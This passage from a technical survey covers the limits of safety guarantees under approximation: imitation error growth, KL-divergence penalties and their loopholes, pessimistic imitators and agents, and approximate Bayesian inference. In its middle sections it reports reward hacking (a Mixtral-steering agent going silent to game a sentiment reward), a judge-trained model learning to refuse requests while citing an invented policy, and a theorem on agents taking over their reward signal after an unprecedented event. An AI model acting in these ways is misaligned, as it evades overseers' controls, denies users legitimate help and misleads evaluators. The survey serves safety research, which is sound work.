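Simchowitz and colleagues found that a clone can avoid the exponential error growth in their construction by committing to several actions at a time, or by using certain kinds of randomness. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. The walking robot has continuous actions too, so exponential growth is not inevitable in practice. But *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked the effects of errors in single actions in systems that commit to several actions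 at a time, and found few states in which the errors clearly died out. Where the measurements gave a clear rate, the errors often grew.

### The deadly triad

Some approximations have no finite multiplier. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a "deadly triad" of three techniques that are harmless separately but can make value estimates grow without limit when combined. Function approximation replaces a table of values with a network or formula that has fewer adjustable weights. Bootstrapping moves the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next, without waiting for the rewards that follow. Off-policy learning uses data from a different policy than the one the agent is evaluating.

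*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states, no rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself, so both true values are 0. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state in a table, bootstrapping brings both estimates to 0. If it instead stores a single weight *w* and estimates the values as *w* and 2*w*, a move from state 1 to state 2 corrects *w* towards 0.99 × 2*w*, which is nearly twice as large. With a step size of 0.1, each update in state 1 multiplies *w* by 1.098, and 100 of them turn a weight of 1 into about 11,500. An update in state 2 shrinks *w* by 0.4%. An agent that follows the process spends all its time after the first step in state 2, so its weight shrinks to 0. But if more than about 4% of the training data come from state 1, the weight grows without bound.

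Realizability holds in this example, since *w* = 0 represents the true values exactly, but it does not help. The value iteration bound does not apply because it requires every round to be accurate to within ε in every state, and here each correction for state 1 makes the estimate for state 2 worse.

The combination does not always fail. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes, the deep Q-network succeeded on Atari games with all three techniques. Several theorems now identify conditions for convergence, mostly for linear approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state:

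- *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence if γ < 2/(*c*+1), where *c* is the largest factor by which the frequencies of transitions in the data differ from those under the agent's own policy. For γ = 0.99, they may differ by only about 2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.
- Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for evaluating a fixed policy. In the one-weight example, they reduce to the 4% threshold.
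- Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, study Q-learning. If the agent chooses actions with a suitable kind of randomness, its weights stay bounded on average. Unlike the entries of a table, they need not settle on the right values.

Engineers often stabilize learning with a target network, a copy of the weights that they hold fixed for many updates and use for bootstrapping. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), linear Q-learning with a target network and a cap on the estimates is provably stable, up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values. But Wu and colleagues show that a target network can make divergence worse if some features are redundant. For neural networks, *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) shows that normalizing a layer's outputs and penalizing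 large weights limits the terms that cause instability, and that the part due to nonlinearity shrinks as the layer gets wider.

### What makes a bound usable

A bound is useful to an operator only if the operator can measure the error and the bound guarantees a loss well below the maximum possible. These requirements often conflict. At γ = 0.99, Singh and Yee's bound multiplies the error by 198, but the error is the distance from the true optimal values. Measuring that error requires knowing the optimal values, which would make the estimates unnecessary. The bound for value iteration uses the fitting error in each round, which a programmer can check on a sample of states, but it multiplies that error by 19,800.

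The simulation lemma requires the largest model error in any state, which can't be measured from samples. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the model. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning uses the average error over the data already collected, which is easier to measure, and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Both bounds still grow with the square of the effective horizon.

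The bound of Ross and colleagues comes closest to meeting both requirements, because an operator can run the finished learner and ask the expert about the states it reaches. If the expert agrees with the learner in one randomly chosen state from each of 3,000 separate runs, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. For *T* = 100 and *u* = 1, the extra cost is then at most 0.1 out of 100. Somebody still has to establish that *u* is small, meaning that the expert could recover from any single mistake. A low average error is much weaker evidence about a planner's model, because the planner searches for plans with high predicted value and may find the rare states where the model's errors make a plan look better than it is.

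## How a small error can void a safety guarantee

The bounds on reward loss from planning and imitation errors shrink as the errors shrink. Safety guarantees often lack this property. An approximation that is nearly perfect on average can void them completely, because many safety properties are thresholds and an optimizing agent tends to find the places where the approximation is wrong.

### Thresholds and optimizers

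Suppose an ideal agent provably never deletes its user's files, but a network trained to copy it deletes them with probability 0.1% at each step. The two behave almost identically at any given step, but over 1,000 steps the network has a 63% chance of deleting the files at least once. A smaller per-step probability lowers this chance, but the guarantee holds for the network only if that probability is zero.

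An optimizer makes a small error more dangerous. Suppose a model correctly predicts the value of all but one of 10,000 plans, and rates that one, which is harmful, above all the others. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value is certain to pick the harmful one, while an agent that picks at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in language models. The researchers fine-tuned several judge models to copy the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to earn high scores from the judges. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only somewhat better than judges that did not, but training against the two kinds of judge had very different effects. When the judge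 did not reason, the smaller model's score from that judge kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. When the judge reasoned, the smaller model learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy and state that its refusal was appropriate. These answers earned high scores even from gpt-oss-120b.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often make a chatbot by training a network to predict human text and then using reinforcement learning to raise its score on some measure of good answers. Since the measure is imperfect, they may penalize the network for moving away from the original text predictor, which researchers call the base policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the new policy π from the base policy β:

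$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

The penalty is measured in nats. An agent that always does something the base policy does once in 22,000 times incurs a penalty of 10 nats, and an agent that sometimes does what the base policy never does incurs an infinite one. If the base policy were a trusted person, any finite limit on the penalty would therefore rule out everything that person would never do.

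*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the argument fails when the base policy only imitates people, as it does in practice. Let heads stand for a harmful action, and suppose that the trusted person's coin never lands heads, while the imitator's and the agent's coins each land heads 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is about 0.01 nats, and that of the agent from the imitator is zero, but that of the agent from the person is infinite. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. If the agent's divergence from the imitator is allowed to reach 5 nats, the agent could even make its coin land heads every time, which is a divergence of 4.6 nats.

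Training an imitator on recordings of a person makes the KL divergence KL(person ‖ imitator) small. This penalizes the imitator for giving too little probability to what the person does, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to what the person never does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not remove that small probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the best policy under such a penalty can still produce bad outputs whenever the base policy can.

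### After an unprecedented event

To test whether a better imitator would solve the problem, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal one. It predicts a trusted person's actions with Solomonoff's method, weighting programs by length as AIXI does. An agent then maximizes a reward while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator within a budget. Their main theorem, proved below, concerns the first time some event *E* happens.

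1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that behaves identically until *E* happens, and from then on searches for a policy worth more than some target *v* and follows it. The target can be any value below the best achievable.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ covers descriptions of the reward function, the event and the target, plus a small constant for the search code. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
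3. Until *E* happens, both programs make the same predictions. Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors, so no amount of data changes the ratio.
4. Doing this for every program shows that when *E* happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's posterior predicts that the person will now pursue the reward. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

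The last step bounds the KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy from the imitator by Δ ln 2 nats. The published theorem states a bound about twice as large. If Δ is 100 bits, an agent can switch to a policy with near-maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by at most 69 nats over the rest of its life. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action. The imitator acting alone might behave this way only once in 10^30 lifetimes, but an agent allowed a divergence of 69 nats can do it every time.

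The theorem requires a simple event that has not yet happened, so more training data helps only by using up simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that such events never run out, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching the trillionth time step, for example, takes very few bits to describe. An agent that copies the imitator until such a moment uses none of its budget and has all of it left for afterwards.

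One term in Δ is hard to estimate, because describing the target also involves the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues note that *v* can be tuned to keep this description short, though this may lower the reward. The theorem also doesn't prove that the policy that stays close to the imitator is harmful. To reach that conclusion, they assume that the agent can get near-maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of the reward signal and stopping anyone who would interfere, and that it is clever enough to recognize this.

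KL divergence is still better than total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Moving 1% of the probability gives a total variation distance of 0.01 wherever it goes, even to an action the base policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent under a total variation limit raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward, even when the base policy is the trusted person and not an imitation. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could cause a catastrophe in 1% of its lifetimes that no finite KL limit around that person would allow.

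### The Mixtral experiment

To test whether a real predictor has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate sentiment model's rating of how positive the reply was. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. The usual practice is to apply a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word), but this proved hard to tune. The agent ignored a low penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and a higher one kept it from getting started. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

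The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. Silence drew on the budget mostly in the first few turns. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. A budget of 20 nats also let the agent switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. With 10 nats, it drifted only partly into silence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, which halved the budget per token, empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

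Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. It rated the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable in 71% and 96% of pairs, respectively.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is their judgement, and they did not measure it. The experiment does show that an agent can steer a language model into a simple, unusual pattern with a small, one-off use of its budget, which is the core of the proof. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that near-optimal policies are simple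 in general, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its being optimal. It also doesn't show the predicted catastrophe, and they consider both the base model and the training too weak to produce one. Their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can run, and Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. On that view, the silence is another case of an optimizer exploiting a network within a small allowed distance, and explaining it may not require Bayesian theory.

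Experiments from 2026 test the KL penalty more than the theory behind it. Liu and colleagues omitted the penalty from their main runs because it had not improved performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied its strength on a small model, Pythia 1B. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to its base but left it less room to explore, because the penalty limits how far a policy moves regardless of direction. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies training on rewards that wrong answers can also earn, a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. It kept the model close to the base model's mix of rewarded answers, which was worse than the mix training would otherwise have reached. None of these experiments examines what happens after an unprecedented event. The penalty is also less common than in 2024, when Cohen and colleagues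 wrote that all leading language models used it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models whose developers omitted it.

### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already defined one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It ranks its models of the person by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator leaves the choice to the person.

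In a toy example, the person recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. At one point, the plausible models gave a certain kind of restaurant probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. The imitator started with about half a million models and asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

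If the true model μ of the person is among those the imitator keeps, its probability ν for each action is at most μ's. Replacing μ by ν in the KL formula makes the denominator smaller, and so

$$\nu(x)\le\mu(x)\ \text{ for every action } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)$$

An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and so does any agent within a finite number of nats of the imitator. This imitator excludes an action if even one plausible model rules it out, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models and so gives the action some probability if any of them allows it.

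The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true model is among those the learner considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Under that assumption, the true model stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. If *w* is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, α must be 10^−8 or less. The designer has to estimate *w* without knowing which model is true.

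A small α keeps more models in play and leads to more questions. The theorem that limits the questions adds up the cube of the probability of asking at each step and bounds the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Here θ is the probability of asking and |*A*| is the number of actions. θ must fall towards zero, but it can fall so slowly that the imitator never stops asking questions. In the restaurant example, where α was 10^−14, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10^50, so the bound would still hold if the imitator asked at every step for longer than any machine could run. The imitator asked only 487 questions, which suggests that the bound is extremely loose. The theorem also covers only the imitator acting alone, whereas an agent built around it to optimize a reward may seek out situations where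 the models disagree.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events sufficiently unlikely under the person stay unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is weak too. With two actions, a prior weight of one half on the true model and α = 0.01, it is informative about a 1,000-step run only for events whose probability under the person is below about 10^−21,000.

Another objection is that the repair excludes too much. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter writes that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. A second points out that a cure for malaria may deserve a high reward even if some steps towards it are ones no person would take. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass people. They aim for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

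### A pessimistic agent

Pessimism can also apply to the agent's model of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that keeps just enough of its most probable world-models to cover a share β of its posterior, such as 95%. It follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Since this discourages exploration, the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent would. Like Mentee, it does at least as well as the mentor in the limit and hands over control ever more rarely.

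Its safety theorem, like the proof against KL budgets, relies on a hypothesis that no past data can rule out. For an event *E* that has never happened, the hypothesis is a world identical to the real one except that all rewards are zero once *E* happens. If the agent keeps this world among its models, any plan that triggers *E* at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or hands over to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is now the prior weight of the hypothetical world.

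*E* only has to be simple enough to compute for the agent's class of models to include the hypothetical world. Nobody needs to describe *E* to the agent or recognize it in advance. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If the hypothetical world takes 40 bits to describe, limiting the risk to 1% requires β to be within about 10^−14 of 1, and with a β of 95% the theorem guarantees nothing.

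Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids new kinds of event but does not copy its mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Approximating the minimum

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that does run on existing models. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and tends to reject it if several of the others assign it a much lower probability. After *R* rejections it gives no answer. If the designer counts on *s* of the models being safe, the risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s*. For example, if two of three models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million, setting *s* = 2 and *R*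 = 10 keeps the risk to at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The method in a follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for the task. Both methods need several models that are already safe, and consensus sampling often gives no answer if the safe models rarely assign similar probabilities to an output.

The pessimistic imitator instead needs a set of models that includes a correct model of the person. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate such a set tractably, which is why they could not test their repair. They consider an ensemble of separately trained networks a possible step towards one, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. For example, five networks trained on the same recordings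 may all give a small probability to an action that the person would never take, in which case the minimum of the five is also above zero.

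## Replacing exact Bayesian inference with an approximation

AIXI, Mentee and the pessimistic agents all use an exact posterior. An implemented system can only estimate it, and the direction of the estimation error often matters more than its size in determining whether a guarantee still holds.

### What exact updating guarantees

If the true environment has prior weight *w*, a Bayesian learner's expected total prediction error is at most ln(1/*w*), however long it runs. The error at each step is the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over the possible next observations. The learner's prediction is a weighted average that includes the truth with weight *w*, so it gives every sequence of observations at least *w* times its true probability. The KL divergence of the truth from the prediction is therefore at most ln(1/*w*) for sequences of any length. *Approximate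 Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the fact that the expected total squared error never exceeds this divergence. For an environment with weight 2^−100, the expected total is at most about 69, an average of less than 0.0001 per step over a million steps.

The bound covers only the observations the agent receives. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's theory, notes that the agent may still hold false beliefs about what would have happened under another policy.

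Exact updating is also coherent. A learner that updates on half the data and then on the other half reaches the same posterior as one that uses all the data at once. An exact learner is also calibrated under its own prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) states one version of this property: if the environments are drawn from the prior, the average variance of the posterior equals the average squared error of its estimates. The learner is then as uncertain as it should be on average, though it may be badly overconfident in a particular environment.

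### Why systems approximate

Exact inference can be hard even when the hypotheses have a short description. A Bayesian network describes many variables by giving the probabilities of each one given the values of the few that directly influence it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating them to within a fixed margin is also NP-hard.

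A small example shows why inference can remain hard even when a rough estimate is enough. Take a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables, and set each variable by tossing a fair coin. Toss ten extra coins and one more called *Z*. Now suppose we learn that either *Z* landed heads and the formula came out true, or *Z* landed tails and all the other *n* + 10 coins landed heads. If no assignment makes the formula true, *Z* certainly landed tails. If at least one does, *Z* landed heads with a probability of at least 1,024/1,025. Anyone who could estimate that probability to within 0.4 could therefore tell whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. These results concern the worst case, and many networks that people use are much easier.

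Engineers mostly use three kinds of approximation:

- Variational inference picks the distribution closest to the posterior from a simple family, usually by minimizing the KL divergence of the approximation from the posterior. The result is often too narrow. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.99 and the family allows no correlations, the best Gaussian fit understates the standard deviation of each by a factor of seven.
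- Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk that, in the long run, visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights. A walk that stops too early may have missed a whole region.
- An ensemble consists of several separately trained models, each of which stands for a draw from the posterior. An ensemble of five equally weighted models can give a hypothesis a weight of 0% or 20%, but not 1%.

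### Small errors in Thompson sampling

With an exact posterior to draw its hypotheses from, Thompson sampling has a regret on slot machines that grows roughly as √*T* over *T* pulls under standard assumptions. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether this holds if the approximation *Q* stays close to the posterior *P* at every step. They measured closeness by the α-divergence, which for a list of hypotheses *h* with weights *P*(*h*) and *Q*(*h*) is

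$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left[\sum_h P(h)\left(\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1\right]$$

The α-divergence approaches KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) as α approaches 1, and KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) as α approaches 0. When α is high, it mainly penalizes *Q* for assigning too little probability to hypotheses that are plausible under *P*, and when α is low, for assigning too much to hypotheses that have almost no probability under *P*.

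Two slot machines are enough to reproduce their main constructions. As before, the agent knows that the right machine pays on half of its pulls, but not whether the left one pays on 80% or 20%.

Suppose that the left machine is stingy, and that the approximation always keeps the weight of "generous" at 1% or more. As the exact weight falls towards zero, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) approaches 0.01 nats and never exceeds it. But the agent still pulls left at least 1% of the time, losing 0.3 coins each time. It therefore loses at least 3,000 coins in a million pulls, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

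Suppose the left machine is generous, but the prior gives this a probability of only 1% and the approximation rounds that down to zero. KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is again 0.01 nats. The agent always pulls right, so it learns nothing about the left machine. The exact posterior therefore never changes, and the error never grows. The agent loses 300,000 coins in a million pulls. Exact Thompson sampling would have pulled left about once in the first hundred pulls and begun to learn.

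Phan and colleagues prove that the first kind of failure can occur for every α above 0 and the second, under suitable priors, for every α below 1. Bounding any single α-divergence, however tightly, therefore does not guarantee that regret per pull falls to zero. They add that regret can still be low, since a particular approximation's errors may be harmless.

The agent can avoid the second failure by pulling a random machine with a probability that falls towards zero slowly enough for it to try each machine infinitely often. With a probability of 1/*t* at pull *t*, only about 14 of the first million pulls are random. In the example, a single payout from the left machine lowers the exact posterior weight of "stingy" from 99% to 96%. An approximation that still leads the agent never to pull left is then 0.04 nats from the exact posterior, which exceeds a limit of 0.02. A higher limit takes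 more payouts to exceed, but the exact posterior eventually puts so much weight on the left machine being generous that the agent cannot keep ignoring that machine under any fixed limit. Phan and colleagues prove that this method works for every α of 0 or below, even if the permitted error is large.

Forced exploration cannot fix the first failure, because in that case the exact posterior is already right and the approximation does not reflect it. In simulations, random pulls lowered the regret of ensembles and variational inference on a problem with 50 machines, but did not help an approximation that was too wide. In an environment with traps, random actions also bring back the danger that Cohen and colleagues described.

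### A condition that preserves the √*T* rate

*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) proves a regret bound for approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits, where *d* numbers describe each option and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Exact Thompson sampling has a regret bound of order *d*^(3/2)√*T* over *T* steps, ignoring logarithms. The approximate version has a bound of the same order if two α-divergences that measure the approximation error, one with an α above 1 and the other with an α below 0, stay below a fixed finite limit, however large, at every step. If only one divergence has a limit, regret can again grow in proportion to time.

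Both slot machine examples violate the two-sided condition. An approximation that keeps a weight of 1% on a hypothesis whose exact weight is one in a million has a divergence of 50 at α = −1, and the divergence grows without bound as the exact weight falls. An approximation that gives zero weight to a hypothesis with an exact weight of 1% has an infinite divergence at α = 2. The two outcomes therefore differ in whether the approximation keeps enough weight on hypotheses that are plausible under the exact posterior and little enough on those that are nearly ruled out.

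With the approximation, the bound has the same rate but worse constants. One factor in the bound is the reciprocal of the probability that a random draw is optimistic enough to make the agent explore. For an exact Gaussian posterior, this probability is at least 16%. With α = 2 and a limit of 1, the theorem guarantees only 0.84% for the approximation, so this factor becomes 19 times as large.

It is also hard to tell whether a real system meets the condition. Variational inference usually minimizes the divergence at α = 0, which is in neither of the required ranges. Computing either divergence exactly requires the posterior that the engineer could not compute. Huang and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods based on Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards more probable hypotheses, can make the error vanish as data accumulate. Other researchers have used this to prove good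 regret rates for particular problems.

### Exact updating on the wrong hypotheses

Better inference does not help if the learner is misspecified. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time. If 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads, exact updating from equal weights gives odds of about 10^29 to 1 in favour of 40%. The learner is practically certain of something false, and more tosses will make it more certain.

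*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews theorems showing that, under regularity conditions, a misspecified learner's posterior settles on the hypothesis q that minimizes KL(p‖q), where p is the true distribution. Such a learner's stated uncertainty is unreliable. If a sensor records every reading four times and the learner treats the copies as independent, its 95% intervals will be half as wide as they should be and will contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

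Sometimes the learner never settles on a good approximation. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, when in fact the tosses come out as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each long block, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just been landing, but the next block consists entirely of the other side. Each block is twice as long as the last, so the learner is wrong for longer and longer periods.

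Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can fail in ordinary linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of input variables to noisy data. Their model assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere, but in their data it varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards ever more complicated models, whereas more data normally makes it easier to reject unnecessary complexity.

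They propose tempering, which slows the learner's updates by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power λ, usually below 1, before applying Bayes' rule. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses λ from the data, and they describe its results on their examples as encouraging. For the sensor that records everything four times, λ = 1/4 corrects the error exactly. For the fair coin, λ = 0.1 reduces the odds after 1,000 tosses from 10^29:1 to about 800:1, but they still favour the same false hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the odds are 10^29:1 again. Jewson adds that a single λ cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. Tempering also leaves the set of hypotheses unchanged, whereas infra-Bayesianism replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions.

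Neural networks sometimes predict better with the opposite adjustment, which makes the posterior more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. The result is called a cold posterior. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that sampling a network's weights from an approximate posterior gave worse predictions than conventional training, and that the predictions improved with a cold posterior. Either the priors and models in use are wrong in some way that the cold posterior compensates for, or the samples did not represent the posterior well.

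### Networks trained to predict like a Bayesian

A network can also approximate Bayesian prediction even if no one computes a posterior over its weights. Suppose a designer repeatedly draws a task from a prior, generates a sequence of data from that task, and uses the logarithmic loss to train a network to predict each item from the earlier ones. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the exact Bayesian predictor for that prior. The predictor in Scientist AI, a proposal for a safe AI system, relies on a related idea.

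Real training does not reach the minimum expected loss. Li and Teng assume that the network's expected loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above that minimum. They prove that the extra squared error is at most a constant times η when averaged over environments drawn from the prior. They also prove that it can be of order η/*w* in a single environment with prior weight *w*.

The proof uses a predictor that errs only after a rare opening. Suppose that an environment with a prior weight of one in two million always produces the same sequence of zeros and ones, and that the exact Bayesian mixture gives the sequence's opening a probability of one in a million. The predictor matches the mixture except after this opening, where it gives 50% to each symbol for the next 10,000 steps. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, because training almost never produces the opening. But in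 that environment, its total squared error is at least 5,000, while exact updating would keep it below 15. A low training loss is therefore little evidence of accuracy in rare environments, and ensuring accuracy there requires including more of them in training. If deployment makes each environment at most *C* times as common as in training, the error bound is of order log *C* + *C*η.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) aimed for the broadest possible prior by training networks on the outputs of programs run on a universal computer. The best predictor of this data approaches Solomonoff's as the limits on the programs' length and running time are relaxed. They conclude that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so nobody can measure exactly how far the networks are from it.

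Large language models learn from human text, so no one chose their prior. They do adapt to examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and Falck and colleagues tested whether this adaptation is Bayesian. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to predict the next one. If the order of patients does not matter, a Bayesian model's prediction for patient 100 must equal its prediction for patient 51. If the model fills in the missing results before patient 100 by sampling from its own predictions, its prediction for patient 100 must stay the same on average, because invented data contain no new information.

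The researchers gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families sequences of coin tosses or other random numbers and let the models continue them. After 50 tosses, most models passed the test over the next 25, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but they failed more often when the test covered the next 100. Most also failed clearly on numbers drawn from a bell curve. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the test covers simple artificial data, so the results don't show how closely current models approximate Bayesian inference on ordinary text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so we can't tell from good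 predictions there whether a model is doing Bayesian computation or using learned rules of thumb.

Small networks trained on artificial tasks with a known posterior do better. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind language models, often matched the posteriors produced by computationally intensive Monte Carlo methods. The transformer in *Universal priors* (2026) came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate on its training distribution. On inputs longer than those in training, its behaviour fitted a tempered posterior.

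Two different posteriors can lead to the same predictions, so Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the posterior itself. They gave a small transformer a prompt such as 5 ones and 27 zeros, sampled many continuations, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior for the unknown probability of a one. With an empty prompt, the same procedure recovered the prior.

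Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on a limited number of tasks drawn from a broader distribution. With eight regression tasks, the recovered posterior matched the exact one on prompts from those tasks. On prompts from new tasks, it matched neither the posterior for the eight training tasks nor the one for the broader distribution. They do not know whether the network departs from Bayesian updating on these prompts or their method stops working. With many more training tasks, the networks behaved as though their prior were the broader distribution, although an exact Bayesian predictor for the training data would have assigned probability only to the training tasks. This error makes the network more useful on new tasks, but it could not have been predicted from a proof about the exact posterior for the training prior.

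## A safety argument for a network trained to approximate a posterior

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, leads an effort to extend a theorem about exact posteriors to a trained network. The planned system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that an action causes harm so that other software can block it. The work began with a bound on harm that requires an exact posterior, and by 2026 it had led to an argument about which networks training is likely to produce.

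### The harm bound

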